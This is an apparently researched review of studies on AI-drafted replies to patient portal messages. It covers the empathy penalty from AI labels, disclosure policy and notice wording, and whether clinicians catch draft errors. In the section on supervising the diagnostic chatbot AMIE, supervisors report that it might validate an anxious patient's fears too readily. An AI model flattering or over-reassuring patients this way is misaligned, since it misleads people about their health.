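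*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and describes two opposing effects. People rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones, but they rate words as less empathic if they believe that AI wrote them. The team calls the second effect the "AI penalty", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. APS Observer's *Teaching* lists some explanations for it, including a general mistrust of machines and a sense that concern is deceptive when it comes from something that can't care. A clinic needs to know how large the penalty is to judge whether patients lose much comfort when they are told that AI wrote the words.

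### The Duke experiment

The best evidence about portal messages comes from a survey at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). In late 2023, the survey went to a standing panel of 2,511 volunteers, nearly all past or current patients, and 1,455 responded.

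The researchers sent each person three invented exchanges over three weeks. In one, a patient asked for a refill, in another about a side effect, and in the most serious about a scan that showed a possible cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each message, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement. The three messages, two authors and three kinds of disclosure made 18 versions, which the researchers assigned at random. Some people therefore read a physician's reply labeled as AI's, or the reverse, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from that of the label.

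People rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the information and how cared for they felt, each on a five-point scale. Text written by AI raised satisfaction by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37), usefulness by 0.28 and feeling cared for by 0.43. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 compared with a human label (0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17). Satisfaction was about the same with a human label as with none. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, but did not ask respondents what they assumed.

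The team found no interaction between author and label. In other words, they saw no sign that the AI label did more damage to AI's words than to a physician's. The two effects can therefore be added to compare an AI reply labelled as AI with a physician's reply labelled as a physician's:

0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17

The openly labelled AI reply still comes out slightly ahead, by 0.17, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.28 if the two estimates are treated as independent. For a clinic that has already decided to use AI drafts, labelling them rather than saying nothing lowers ratings by only 0.09. Across all the replies, 78% of ratings were favourable with an AI label, compared with 81% with no label.

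Cavalier and colleagues expected people to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer, but the label's effect did not detectably vary with seriousness. They suspect that patients had not yet formed views about when AI is acceptable. They also acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect such a difference. If there is one, the sum above would be slightly wrong.

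The experiment has other limits. Respondents were not waiting for real scan results. They came from one health system and had volunteered to advise it. Their median age was 57, and about four in five of those who reported their education had a college degree. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

The comparison between AI and human replies rests on only six replies, two for each message. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and length may matter a good deal. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), 30 members of the public rated replies to real portal messages. They gave AI's replies 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction and clinicians' replies 3.05, but AI's were nearly six times as long, and longer replies from clinicians scored higher than shorter ones. Some of the 0.30 difference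 at Duke may therefore be due to length.

### Feeling heard

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) came closer to real support than the Duke study, in which people judged replies to somebody else's invented problem. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and each received a reply from either Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, or another participant. The researchers told some people the true source and others the wrong one. About 455 people rated the replies.

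AI's words made people feel more heard, but labelling them as AI's reduced that feeling by about as much, so the two effects essentially cancelled out, Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. The label's effect was smaller among people who already felt positive about AI.

The label affected some judgements more than others. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reanalyses the experiment's open data to calculate how much of the variation in people's ratings came from each source.

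| What people rated | Share due to who wrote the reply | Share due to the label |
|---|---|---|
| How heard they felt | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| How connected they felt to the responder | 3.8% | 7.7% |

People who believed that AI had replied still mostly accepted that the reply had captured their situation, but they lost the feeling of connection. This makes sense, because readers can check a summary of their story against what they wrote but have to trust that the responder cares.

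*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Perry and colleagues, further isolates the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. The supposedly human replies seemed more empathic and supportive, and left people with more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic.

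Because AI wrote all the replies, these studies measure the penalty but don't show whether openly labelled AI does better or worse than a real person. The results of Yin and colleagues suggest that the two do about equally well, and the Duke results suggest that labelled AI does slightly better.

### Newer tests of the penalty

The penalty has persisted with more capable models. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of Rubin and colleagues' studies with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 participants, the penalty was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. It was clear for sharing and caring about someone's feelings, but not statistically significant for understanding them. Suspecting that AI had helped a human responder made no significant difference this time, though the sample was much smaller.

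Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a more mixed result with advice to people facing a break-up. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice from humans and from GPT-4 that was labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. Ratings were slightly lower under the AI label, but the difference did not meet the team's strict threshold for significance. AI advice labelled as AI averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.64 for human advice labelled as human.

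Almost a third of participants could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about authorship, and the team excluded them. For the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a robot or a person. This time the AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.31 and ratings of shared emotion by 0.33. The label still had no significant effect on how well the author seemed to understand the person's feelings. The two experiments differed in other ways, but a plausible reading is that an inconspicuous label causes little discomfort because few people notice it. A clinic shouldn't be reassured if its disclosure has no effect on patients, since they may not have noticed it.

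Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them, and always told them the truth about the source. Across four studies, people chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic, said those replies made them feel more heard, and thought more effort had gone into them.

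In the fourth study, 148 people described experiences from their own lives and received replies written for them. The AI replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale. But people received AI replies only about experiences for which they had asked for one, and the human replies came from strangers recruited online. The result shows that AI can please people who opt for it, but it is much weaker evidence of how a patient would react if she wrote to her own doctor and got a reply from AI.

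### Whether text has an uncanny valley

People often explain this kind of discomfort with the "uncanny valley", an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori thought that as robots become more humanlike, people warm to them until the likeness is close but imperfect, when they find the robot eerie. He thought they become comfortable again only when the likeness is nearly complete. The valley is this dip on a graph of comfort against human likeness. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real but feels cold when shaken.

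USC Marshall uses the term "uncanny valley" for the unease that participants reported in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, whose questionnaire asked whether they felt unnerved or creeped out. That unease isn't good evidence of an uncanny valley as Mori described it, because it came from what the researchers had told participants about the author, not from noticing something slightly wrong with the imitation.

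To find an uncanny valley in text, researchers would have to label several replies as AI, ranging from plainly mechanical to almost human, and see whether comfort dipped near the human end. Festor and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing that end, because they used the AI advice that earlier readers had judged most human. Readers who knew that AI had written this advice still rated it above the human advice, although they should have disliked it if near-human text were uncanny. They may still have found it eerie, since nobody asked them about that. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own studies, which measured mainly positive judgements and might have missed people who felt both comforted and disturbed.

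So the evidence supports unease about the source of a message, but not yet an uncanny valley in text. A better model would fix the problem if patients disliked small flaws in the imitation, but not if they dislike receiving concern from a machine. In that case, more fluent sympathy may seem more manipulative to them. Talking avatars are closer to what Mori had in mind, since a face or voice can be slightly wrong in ways that a paragraph can't.

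### People who find a machine easier

Some people are relieved to learn that they are talking to a machine. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) report six studies with 3,341 employed American adults who had experienced, or imagined, minor slights such as a rude remark. People who received support from AI were less afraid of being judged, and this improved their wellbeing afterwards. They also expected little empathy from AI, so they tended to be pleasantly surprised.

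A 20-year-old man quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* told ChatGPT about losing his father. He opened up more because he didn't feel he "was being a burden". Patients who worry about wasting a busy doctor's time may feel the same.

Raveendhran and Foulk caution that they studied brief support after small upsets, such as a colleague's rudeness, and measured its effects immediately. Their findings may not apply to patients facing something as serious as a cancer diagnosis. The benefit of low expectations may also fade as people get used to warm chatbots. The relief from judgement could last longer, but it depends on the patient knowing that no person is reading. Patients would lose that relief if a clinic hid its use of AI. If staff do read the conversations, the clinic must say so, or patients will confide in the mistaken belief that no one is reading.

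### Honesty when it may reduce comfort

Cavalier and colleagues set out three policies for a health system that uses AI to answer messages. It can say nothing, tell everyone, or let patients decide whether to be told.

Not telling patients preserves a little satisfaction, about 0.09 points in the Duke experiment, as long as they don't find out. Those who do may react worse than the experiments suggest. The Duke respondents rated invented messages, knew the stated source when they did so, and had no history with the doctor. The experiment therefore couldn't measure what a woman loses when she has kept a message from her doctor since her miscarriage and learns a year later that software wrote it.

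Failing to disclose AI use can also harm clinicians who write their own messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which patient advisers could not tell whether a person or AI had written 76% of the messages. Once patients know that some clinics use AI without saying so, they can't tell which messages to suspect. Perry warns, in comments published by Hebrew University, that as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated, "the perceived sincerity" may begin to disappear. A doctor who spends ten minutes writing to a bereaved patient would then get less credit for it because other doctors had used AI without saying so. Rubin and colleagues' finding about suspected AI help supports Perry's warning, though Zhao's smaller study did not confirm it.

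Telling all patients about the automation makes them slightly less comfortable on average, but the moral case for telling them does not depend on their liking it. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that possible dissatisfaction should not stop a health system from disclosing. The small average effect could still include a few patients who mind a great deal among many who don't mind at all. Disclosure may also affect whether patients follow medical advice. Festor and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to do so if they believed that AI had helped to write it. If a patient ignores sound advice because of the label, the harm is more serious than lower satisfaction. A clinic can reduce that risk by making clear which clinician takes responsibility for the advice.

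Letting patients decide whether to be told that AI drafted a message is "ethically reasonable but practically challenging", according to Cavalier and colleagues. The clinic would have to record each patient's preference and apply it to every message. It would also have to explain that it uses AI before anyone could choose not to be told, so nobody could remain entirely unaware. This choice respects patients who find the notices upsetting, but it doesn't help those who would rather not receive AI-drafted messages at all. They need a choice about the drafting itself.

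On this evidence, a clinic should by default tell patients when it uses AI drafts and let them decline. Disclosure causes too little discomfort to justify secrecy, and the patients who feel it most can opt out of the drafts.

### Which notice patients prefer

Cavalier and colleagues asked their respondents to rank five possible notices, and 893 did so. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke decided to adopt it. The preference was clear, since random choice would have given each notice about 20%, but two-thirds of respondents ranked a different one first.

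The ranking shows which notices people liked, but not what they understood from them, and the team had drafted all five to make patients comfortable with automated tools. The phrase "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. "Written by Dr. T." is accurate if the doctor wrote the reply with help from software, but misleading if software wrote it and the doctor sent it. A patient might prefer this notice because she finds it more comforting to believe that the doctor wrote the reply.

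Stressing human involvement may not remove the penalty, either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) attributed the same kind of medical advice to a human, to AI, or to a human working with AI. In their first study, of 1,050 people, advice attributed to the human–AI pair seemed less empathic than human advice by 0.26 standard deviations, and advice attributed to AI alone by 0.27. Both labels also made the advice seem less reliable, by almost identical amounts.

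If a vague notice bothers patients as much as a plain one, a clinic has little reason to choose it. A notice like the one suggested earlier to guard against deception, "AI drafted this reply and Nurse Okafor revised it", is almost as short as Duke's preferred notice. Nobody has compared the two. A clinic could randomly assign them to patients, then ask how cared for the patients felt and who they thought had written the message.

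### Making the discomfort smaller

The wording of the reply probably matters as much as the wording of the notice. In several of these experiments, the AI label slightly reduced how well a reply seemed to understand the person, but it reduced the reply's apparent warmth much more. The label should therefore do least harm to a draft that shows an understanding of the patient's situation, such as "The pain now wakes you most nights, and the tablets have stopped helping," and most harm to one that professes sympathy, such as "My heart goes out to you." The first sentence is also more honest when software writes it. Some physicians in a study that Hu and colleagues review complained that the drafts' tone was overly nice, and a patient who knows that software wrote the message is likely to find that tone harder to bear.

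If the doctor adds something personal, the notice could identify it with a line such as "Dr Tran wrote the last paragraph herself." Reis, Reis and Kunde's results suggest that without such a line, people discount a joint message as heavily as one written by a machine, so the doctor's own sentences would also lose some of their value. Adding the line is untested as a remedy, and it only works if the doctor really wrote the paragraph.

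Patients should be able to opt out of AI replies for individual messages as well as for all of them. In Wenger and colleagues' final study, stable differences between people accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their choices between a person and AI. The same participant often wanted a person for one problem and AI for another, which a single question at registration would miss. A box beside the message field, saying "Please have a member of staff write my reply", would let a patient accept AI for a refill and decline it when asking about her dying mother. The clinic should say if the human reply will take longer, and it should plan staffing for these requests, because a three-week wait would leave patients with little real choice.

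Some discomfort is more about the service than the words. People interviewed for *Cautious optimism* worried that medical AI could alienate patients and lower standards of care. A patient with that worry may take a notice about AI as a sign that the clinic no longer has time for her. Better phrasing won't change her mind, but the name and number of a person who will ring her back might.

Grave news should come from a person. In the Duke experiment, the AI label did no more harm to the message about a possible cancer than to the one about a refill, but respondents were only imagining the scan, and all of them read a written message without the option of a phone call or an appointment. Festor and colleagues warn that people who acutely need empathy, such as those in palliative care, may be more reluctant to accept it from AI than the volunteers in their experiments. In another study in Hu and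 colleagues' review, people's trust in a chatbot fell as its task became more complex.

None of this proves that a labelled draft would hurt patients with a new diagnosis. The case for having a person break the news rests more on what is at stake if the clinic guesses wrong. A needless phone call takes fifteen minutes of a doctor's time, but a patient may remember for the rest of her life how she learned that she had cancer. Patients also differ over what news they consider serious and how they want to hear it, so staff could ask when they book the scan, "If it shows something serious, who would you like to tell you, and would you want anyone with you?"

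## Whether clinicians keep real control of AI-drafted replies

A notice saying that a nurse approved an AI draft reassures patients because they assume she could have decided otherwise. For that to be true, she needs time to read the patient's message as well as the draft, and she needs to know the patient well enough to tell when a sensible-looking reply is wrong for him. She has to be able to discard the draft without falling behind or having to justify herself. She also has to discard drafts regularly, since the right to reject them doesn't help patients if she never uses it.

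An employer can give clinicians the time, the medical record and the permission they need to check AI-drafted replies. Making checking a habit is harder, because that depends on how people behave when nearly every draft they check is fine.

### Help for people who write first

AI can help people express empathy without taking over. The best evidence is the peer-support trial by Sharma and colleagues (2023) that Lantos discussed. They randomly assigned 300 supporters from the website TalkLife to reply to posts either alone or with a system called HAILEY. Supporters with HAILEY wrote a reply and could then ask for feedback, which suggested phrases to add or replace. Their replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy, and the gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found giving support difficult. Sharma and colleagues saw little sign that people became too reliant on the suggestions, and supporters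 felt more capable afterwards.

The supporters in the HAILEY trial weren't clinicians, and they had no medical facts to check or inbox to clear. The trial also measured their wording rather than its effect on the people who had posted. But its practice of having people write before they see suggestions is worth copying. Someone who has already typed a reply has formed some view of what the other person needs, and can judge whether a suggestion improves the reply. The tools now in clinical inboxes write the draft first, so a nurse may see a finished answer before she has formed her own view.

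Starting from a draft can still produce good replies. In one study of questions about eye disease that Hu and colleagues review, answers that experts based on GPT-4 drafts scored highest for quality and second for empathy, behind answers from GPT-3.5 alone. In a live pilot, more than 90% of nurses believed drafts improved their efficiency, empathy and tone.

### How clinicians use the drafts they get

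Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies. In a Stanford pilot with 162 clinicians, included in Hu and colleagues' review, they used 20% of drafts on average. The figure in New York was 19.4%. Two other pilots in the review had rates of 12% and 17.5%, and the 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses.

Turning down four drafts in five is some evidence of control, but clinicians can leave a draft unused without judging it. The New York system drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered at all. Some San Diego physicians thought the drafts there steered patients towards appointments too often, and a draft that does this is easy to dismiss without much thought. How carefully clinicians read the drafts they do use matters more for patients.

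The evidence that AI drafts save time is mixed. Stanford's clinicians took as long as before to read and answer messages, although they reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76% in New York, but clinicians needed slightly more steps in the inbox. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds and says review and editing may offset it.

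The San Diego researchers compared two groups of physicians, who received drafts at different times, with 70 physicians who received none. With drafts, physicians spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. These results would disappoint a hospital that bought the tool to save time, but one would expect them if physicians were checking the drafts. However, physicians may have spent longer reading only because they had more text to read.

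In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much work a draft would save, without watching anyone edit. Language models drafted replies to patients' messages, and another model matched each draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's own reply. For one set of 300 replies, the team paid clinicians to write good answers without the usual time pressure. Three small models, with no special preparation, produced drafts in which only 7% of the content matched the clinician's reply. The drafts covered 26% of what the clinician had said.

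The team combined these two shares into a score from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the expected reduction in editing. The score averaged 0.10, and the best methods of adapting the models raised it to 0.14. Drafts matched the clinicians' general themes much better (0.58), but the models were particularly poor at drafting questions to get more information from patients, which is a serious weakness when a message's emotional meaning is unclear.

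These scores probably exaggerate the editing that clinicians would do, because a doctor may be happy to send a good reply that she would never have written. If she does, the draft has changed what the patient is told. In an oncology study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, AI drafts offered more education and less direct action than physicians' replies, and physicians' replies became more consistent when they worked from drafts. Greater consistency may be an improvement, especially for patients whose doctors used to send very short replies, but it still means that the software influenced a decision that formally belonged to the doctor.

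### The errors that physicians sent

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area to test how well physicians check AI drafts. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

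PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates. Only five noticed the error involving a child, and only one corrected all four faulty drafts. Yet 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

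For each error, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but didn't adequately address the error. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician who edited a draft also checked it.

The simulation had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians who missed the blood clot might have missed it without a draft too, so the results show that review failed but not how much harm the drafts did. The physicians also knew that no patient was waiting. In one live pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% of all drafts went out with few or no edits. If both percentages refer to the same drafts, clinicians made few or no edits to about one in seven of the drafts they used, well below the 35–45% in the simulation.

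None of the four errors was a failure of empathy, but the drafts about the blood clot and the sick child, like the polite reply to the patient who hadn't slept, read well and left out the most important thing.

### Why people follow a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

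| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Suggestions were wrong far more often than in real systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so we can't infer from these figures how often automation bias occurs in practice.

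A missing suggestion can mislead people too. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. But it supports the earlier worry that staff may look less carefully at messages that distress-detection software hasn't flagged.

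Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to machine advice.

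Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those who could not and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Rejecting suggestions therefore does not prove good judgement, and a clinician's control is useful only if she tends to reject the bad ones.

Sánchez offers an untested hypothesis to explain these results. AI has helped most in tasks such as finding polyps, where it points to a spot that the doctor can inspect. A diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it oneself. The hypothesis fits draft replies well. A nurse can compare a dose with the record in seconds, but to find out whether the draft addresses the patient's real worry, she has to read his message as closely as if there were no draft.

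### What a small failure rate can add up to

The following sum is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that software drafts 1,000 replies and clinicians use 20% of them, as they did at Stanford. In the oncology study mentioned above, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose also that clinicians miss 70% of dangerous drafts, which is roughly what happened in Biro and colleagues' simulation:

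1,000 × 0.20 × 0.07 × 0.70 = 9.8

About ten dangerous messages would reach patients. The true number could easily be much lower. The 7% comes from testing a model that companies have since replaced several times on 100 invented messages to cancer doctors. Clinicians probably discard the worst drafts first, and many patients would question bad advice before acting on it. The calculation is more useful for seeing how the result changes when one of the assumptions does.

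| Assumption | Dangerous messages sent per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.8 |
| Clinicians use 60% of drafts | 29.4 |
| Clinicians miss 35% of the dangers | 4.9 |
| Only 0.7% of drafts are dangerous | 1.0 |
| Only 0.7% are dangerous, but clinicians miss them all | 1.4 |
| Only 0.7% are dangerous, and software sends every draft itself | 7.0 |

On these assumptions, making drafts ten times safer does more good than halving the number of dangers that clinicians miss, even if clinicians then stopped noticing dangers altogether. This matters because people may become less vigilant as errors become rarer. Review is still worthwhile when models are good, because most of the protection in the fifth row comes from clinicians leaving 80% of drafts unused, and that protection disappears if software sends everything. The calculation also covers only medical dangers, so it leaves out frightened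 patients who receive a safe, accurate reply that ignores their fear.

### Whether warm wording hides mistakes

Clinicians may check the empathic part of a draft least. In the San Diego researchers' examples, physicians made substantive changes to drafts but kept the pleasantries. That is a sensible way to save time with "Thank you for your message," but less sensible with "I'm so sorry you're going through this." Under the strong version of "augment, not replace," the clinician should decide whether to say that and in what words.

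A warm tone is also a poor guide to whether the rest of a draft is right. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) had two physicians assess 201 draft replies to real primary care messages at Ohio State University. The drafts built rapport well in 43% of cases and badly in 17%. They gave information well in 21% and badly in 44%. The most common fault in giving information was failing to address what the patient needed to know. These drafts came from GPT-3.5, which had little access to patients' records, so current tools should do better.

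A kind, fluent draft may plausibly make a tired doctor less suspicious, but nobody has shown this directly. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 75% of physicians agreed that the drafts were empathetic and 75% that they were safe, but this doesn't establish that one opinion caused the other. Researchers could test the effect of warmth by giving two groups of clinicians drafts with the same error, one warm and one plain, and counting how many in each group notice it.

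The tone of an AI-drafted reply can itself be a mistake. In a study of 50 messages with negative sentiment, which Hu and colleagues also review, AI replies were about three times as long as clinicians' and could escalate an emotional conversation. For example, a patient who is furious about a lost referral may see three paragraphs of sympathy as evasion. Better instructions to the model solved only some of these problems.

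### Whether clinicians lose the skill

If clinicians rely on software to detect distress and word their replies, they may get worse at both. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

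That is a fall of about a fifth within months, but the study only compared the three months before with the three months after. A change in the patients or the time of year could explain some of it, and no one knows whether the doctors recovered. Applying the result to empathy is a further leap, though detecting polyps and spotting fear in a message about a refill both depend on noticing. Inzlicht and colleagues' warning about people who let AI express concern on their behalf covers the loss of skill in wording, but losing the ability to notice may matter more.

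Many clinicians may not have much of a habit of expressing empathy to lose, judging by how rarely those at Geisinger did so. Good drafts might teach them by example, and the supporters who used HAILEY felt more capable afterwards. Whether people learn or lose a skill may depend on how much of the work they still do themselves. Sánchez suggests that units using AI for images or procedures periodically test their doctors without it. A clinic could do the same by turning drafts off for a week each quarter and having someone rate the replies without knowing which week they came from.

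### Review as a formality

A more cynical objection is that clinician review mainly protects everyone except the clinician. The company can say that its product only makes suggestions, and the hospital can point to a policy that staff must check them. If a bad message gets through, it carries the name of the nurse, who has the least say over the software and her workload. Sánchez observes that countersigning a recommendation without examining it can satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop. The nurse remains legally responsible for what she sends, so even a worthless check can have serious consequences for her.

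Even a conscientious nurse can't detect some faults, because she sees one message at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A drafting tool might similarly write kinder replies to fluent patients than to people writing in a second language. An individual nurse probably wouldn't notice, but somebody with access to thousands of drafts could.

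The objection is a sound criticism of how a hospital might use review, but removing the clinician would leave the patient with even less protection. A hospital that relies on a nurse's approval of each message should have to show how many minutes she had for each one and how often its nurses catch errors.

Clinicians also need a say in whether to adopt the tool, because a doctor who dislikes one her employer has already bought can only reject its drafts one by one. Before Lee and colleagues' analysis, six primary care clinicians at Ohio State spent months testing drafts and helping to improve the instructions. Two dropped out, and the other four all voted against adoption. They said that existing features of the record system could do similar work and that reviewing the drafts increased their mental burden.

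### A doctor watching every conversation

Google tried a much stricter form of oversight in a Boston primary care clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients typed to a chatbot called AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The main analysis covers the 98 patients who attended the appointment. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

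A physician watched each conversation live by video call and screen sharing. The physician had to step in if someone was in danger, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added something three times. They once asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

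This is encouraging, but 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true rate of stops of about 3 in 100. The study excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with their mental health, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they typed. The study included no planted errors, so we can't know how many problems the supervisors would have caught.

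In interviews, many patients called AMIE empathetic and said they felt understood. But patients rated its empathy lower than physicians who read the transcripts did, and fewer than half felt it was honest and trustworthy. Supervisors said it might validate an anxious patient's fears too readily. A doctor reading for safety might let this pass, since each reassuring sentence looks harmless on its own.

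Supervisors had the time and the power to intervene, but they were never the doctors who would treat the patient. Those doctors were supposed to read the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had the chance. The chatbot was separate from the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the transcripts, and some arrived too late to be useful. Doctors found the transcripts helpful in 33 of the 44 cases in which they read them.

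Live supervision is also "resource intensive", according to Brodeur and colleagues, who suggest it as a gold standard for safety. A clinic that had a doctor watch every conversation would use more of the doctor's time than it saved. At Alan Health, a physician rates each reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. This takes fewer resources, but a patient may already have acted on the reply by then. For drafts, which wait for approval anyway, a clinic could start with two people checking each one and move to checking samples if the results are good.

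### Designing a review worth having

The easiest improvement is to produce fewer drafts, and none for messages that need no answer. Better instructions raised the use of drafts in New York from 12% to 20%, and physicians preferred short drafts while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. Lee and colleagues' results suggest offering drafts for common next steps, such as arranging a blood test, and being more cautious about emotion. If a message is angry or about a death, the software could flag it and leave the reply blank.

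Software should give its reasons in a form a clinician can check quickly. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a prediction may increase trust without helping doctors tell good advice from bad. Brodeur and colleagues withheld AMIE's reasoning from doctors, largely because it was too long to read before an appointment. AMIE's confidence was also unrelated to its accuracy. A long rationale for a draft would probably do little good. Highlighting "I haven't slept" in the patient's own message, or linking a dose to the prescription it came from, would be more useful.

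A clinic can also ask for the clinician's judgement before showing her the draft. She would see only the patient's message and choose what it needs: facts, an acknowledgement, a question or a phone call. The software would then draft a reply to match. This comes close to HAILEY's order without making the nurse write everything herself. At five seconds per message, it would take a nurse with forty messages a day just over three minutes. Sánchez makes a similar recommendation, that doctors list their own diagnoses before consulting AI, but nobody has yet tested whether that improves their performance. Some nurses would no doubt start clicking "facts" every time, so the clinic should exempt refills and other routine requests, for which the question would soon become a nuisance.

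Planted errors would show whether clinicians are still paying attention to the drafts. The software would occasionally offer a draft with a known fault, block it if the clinician tried to send it, and tell her immediately. At one draft in 200, a nurse who uses drafts for forty messages a day would see about one a week. Some of the faults should be failures of empathy, such as a cheerful reply to someone who has mentioned a bereavement. Researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but that doesn't show that planting errors reduces it in a clinic. A planted error could also reach a patient if the block failed. A practice inbox would be safer, although people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested. Staff will resent the scheme if managers use the results to discipline individuals, so it makes more sense to report results for the whole team.

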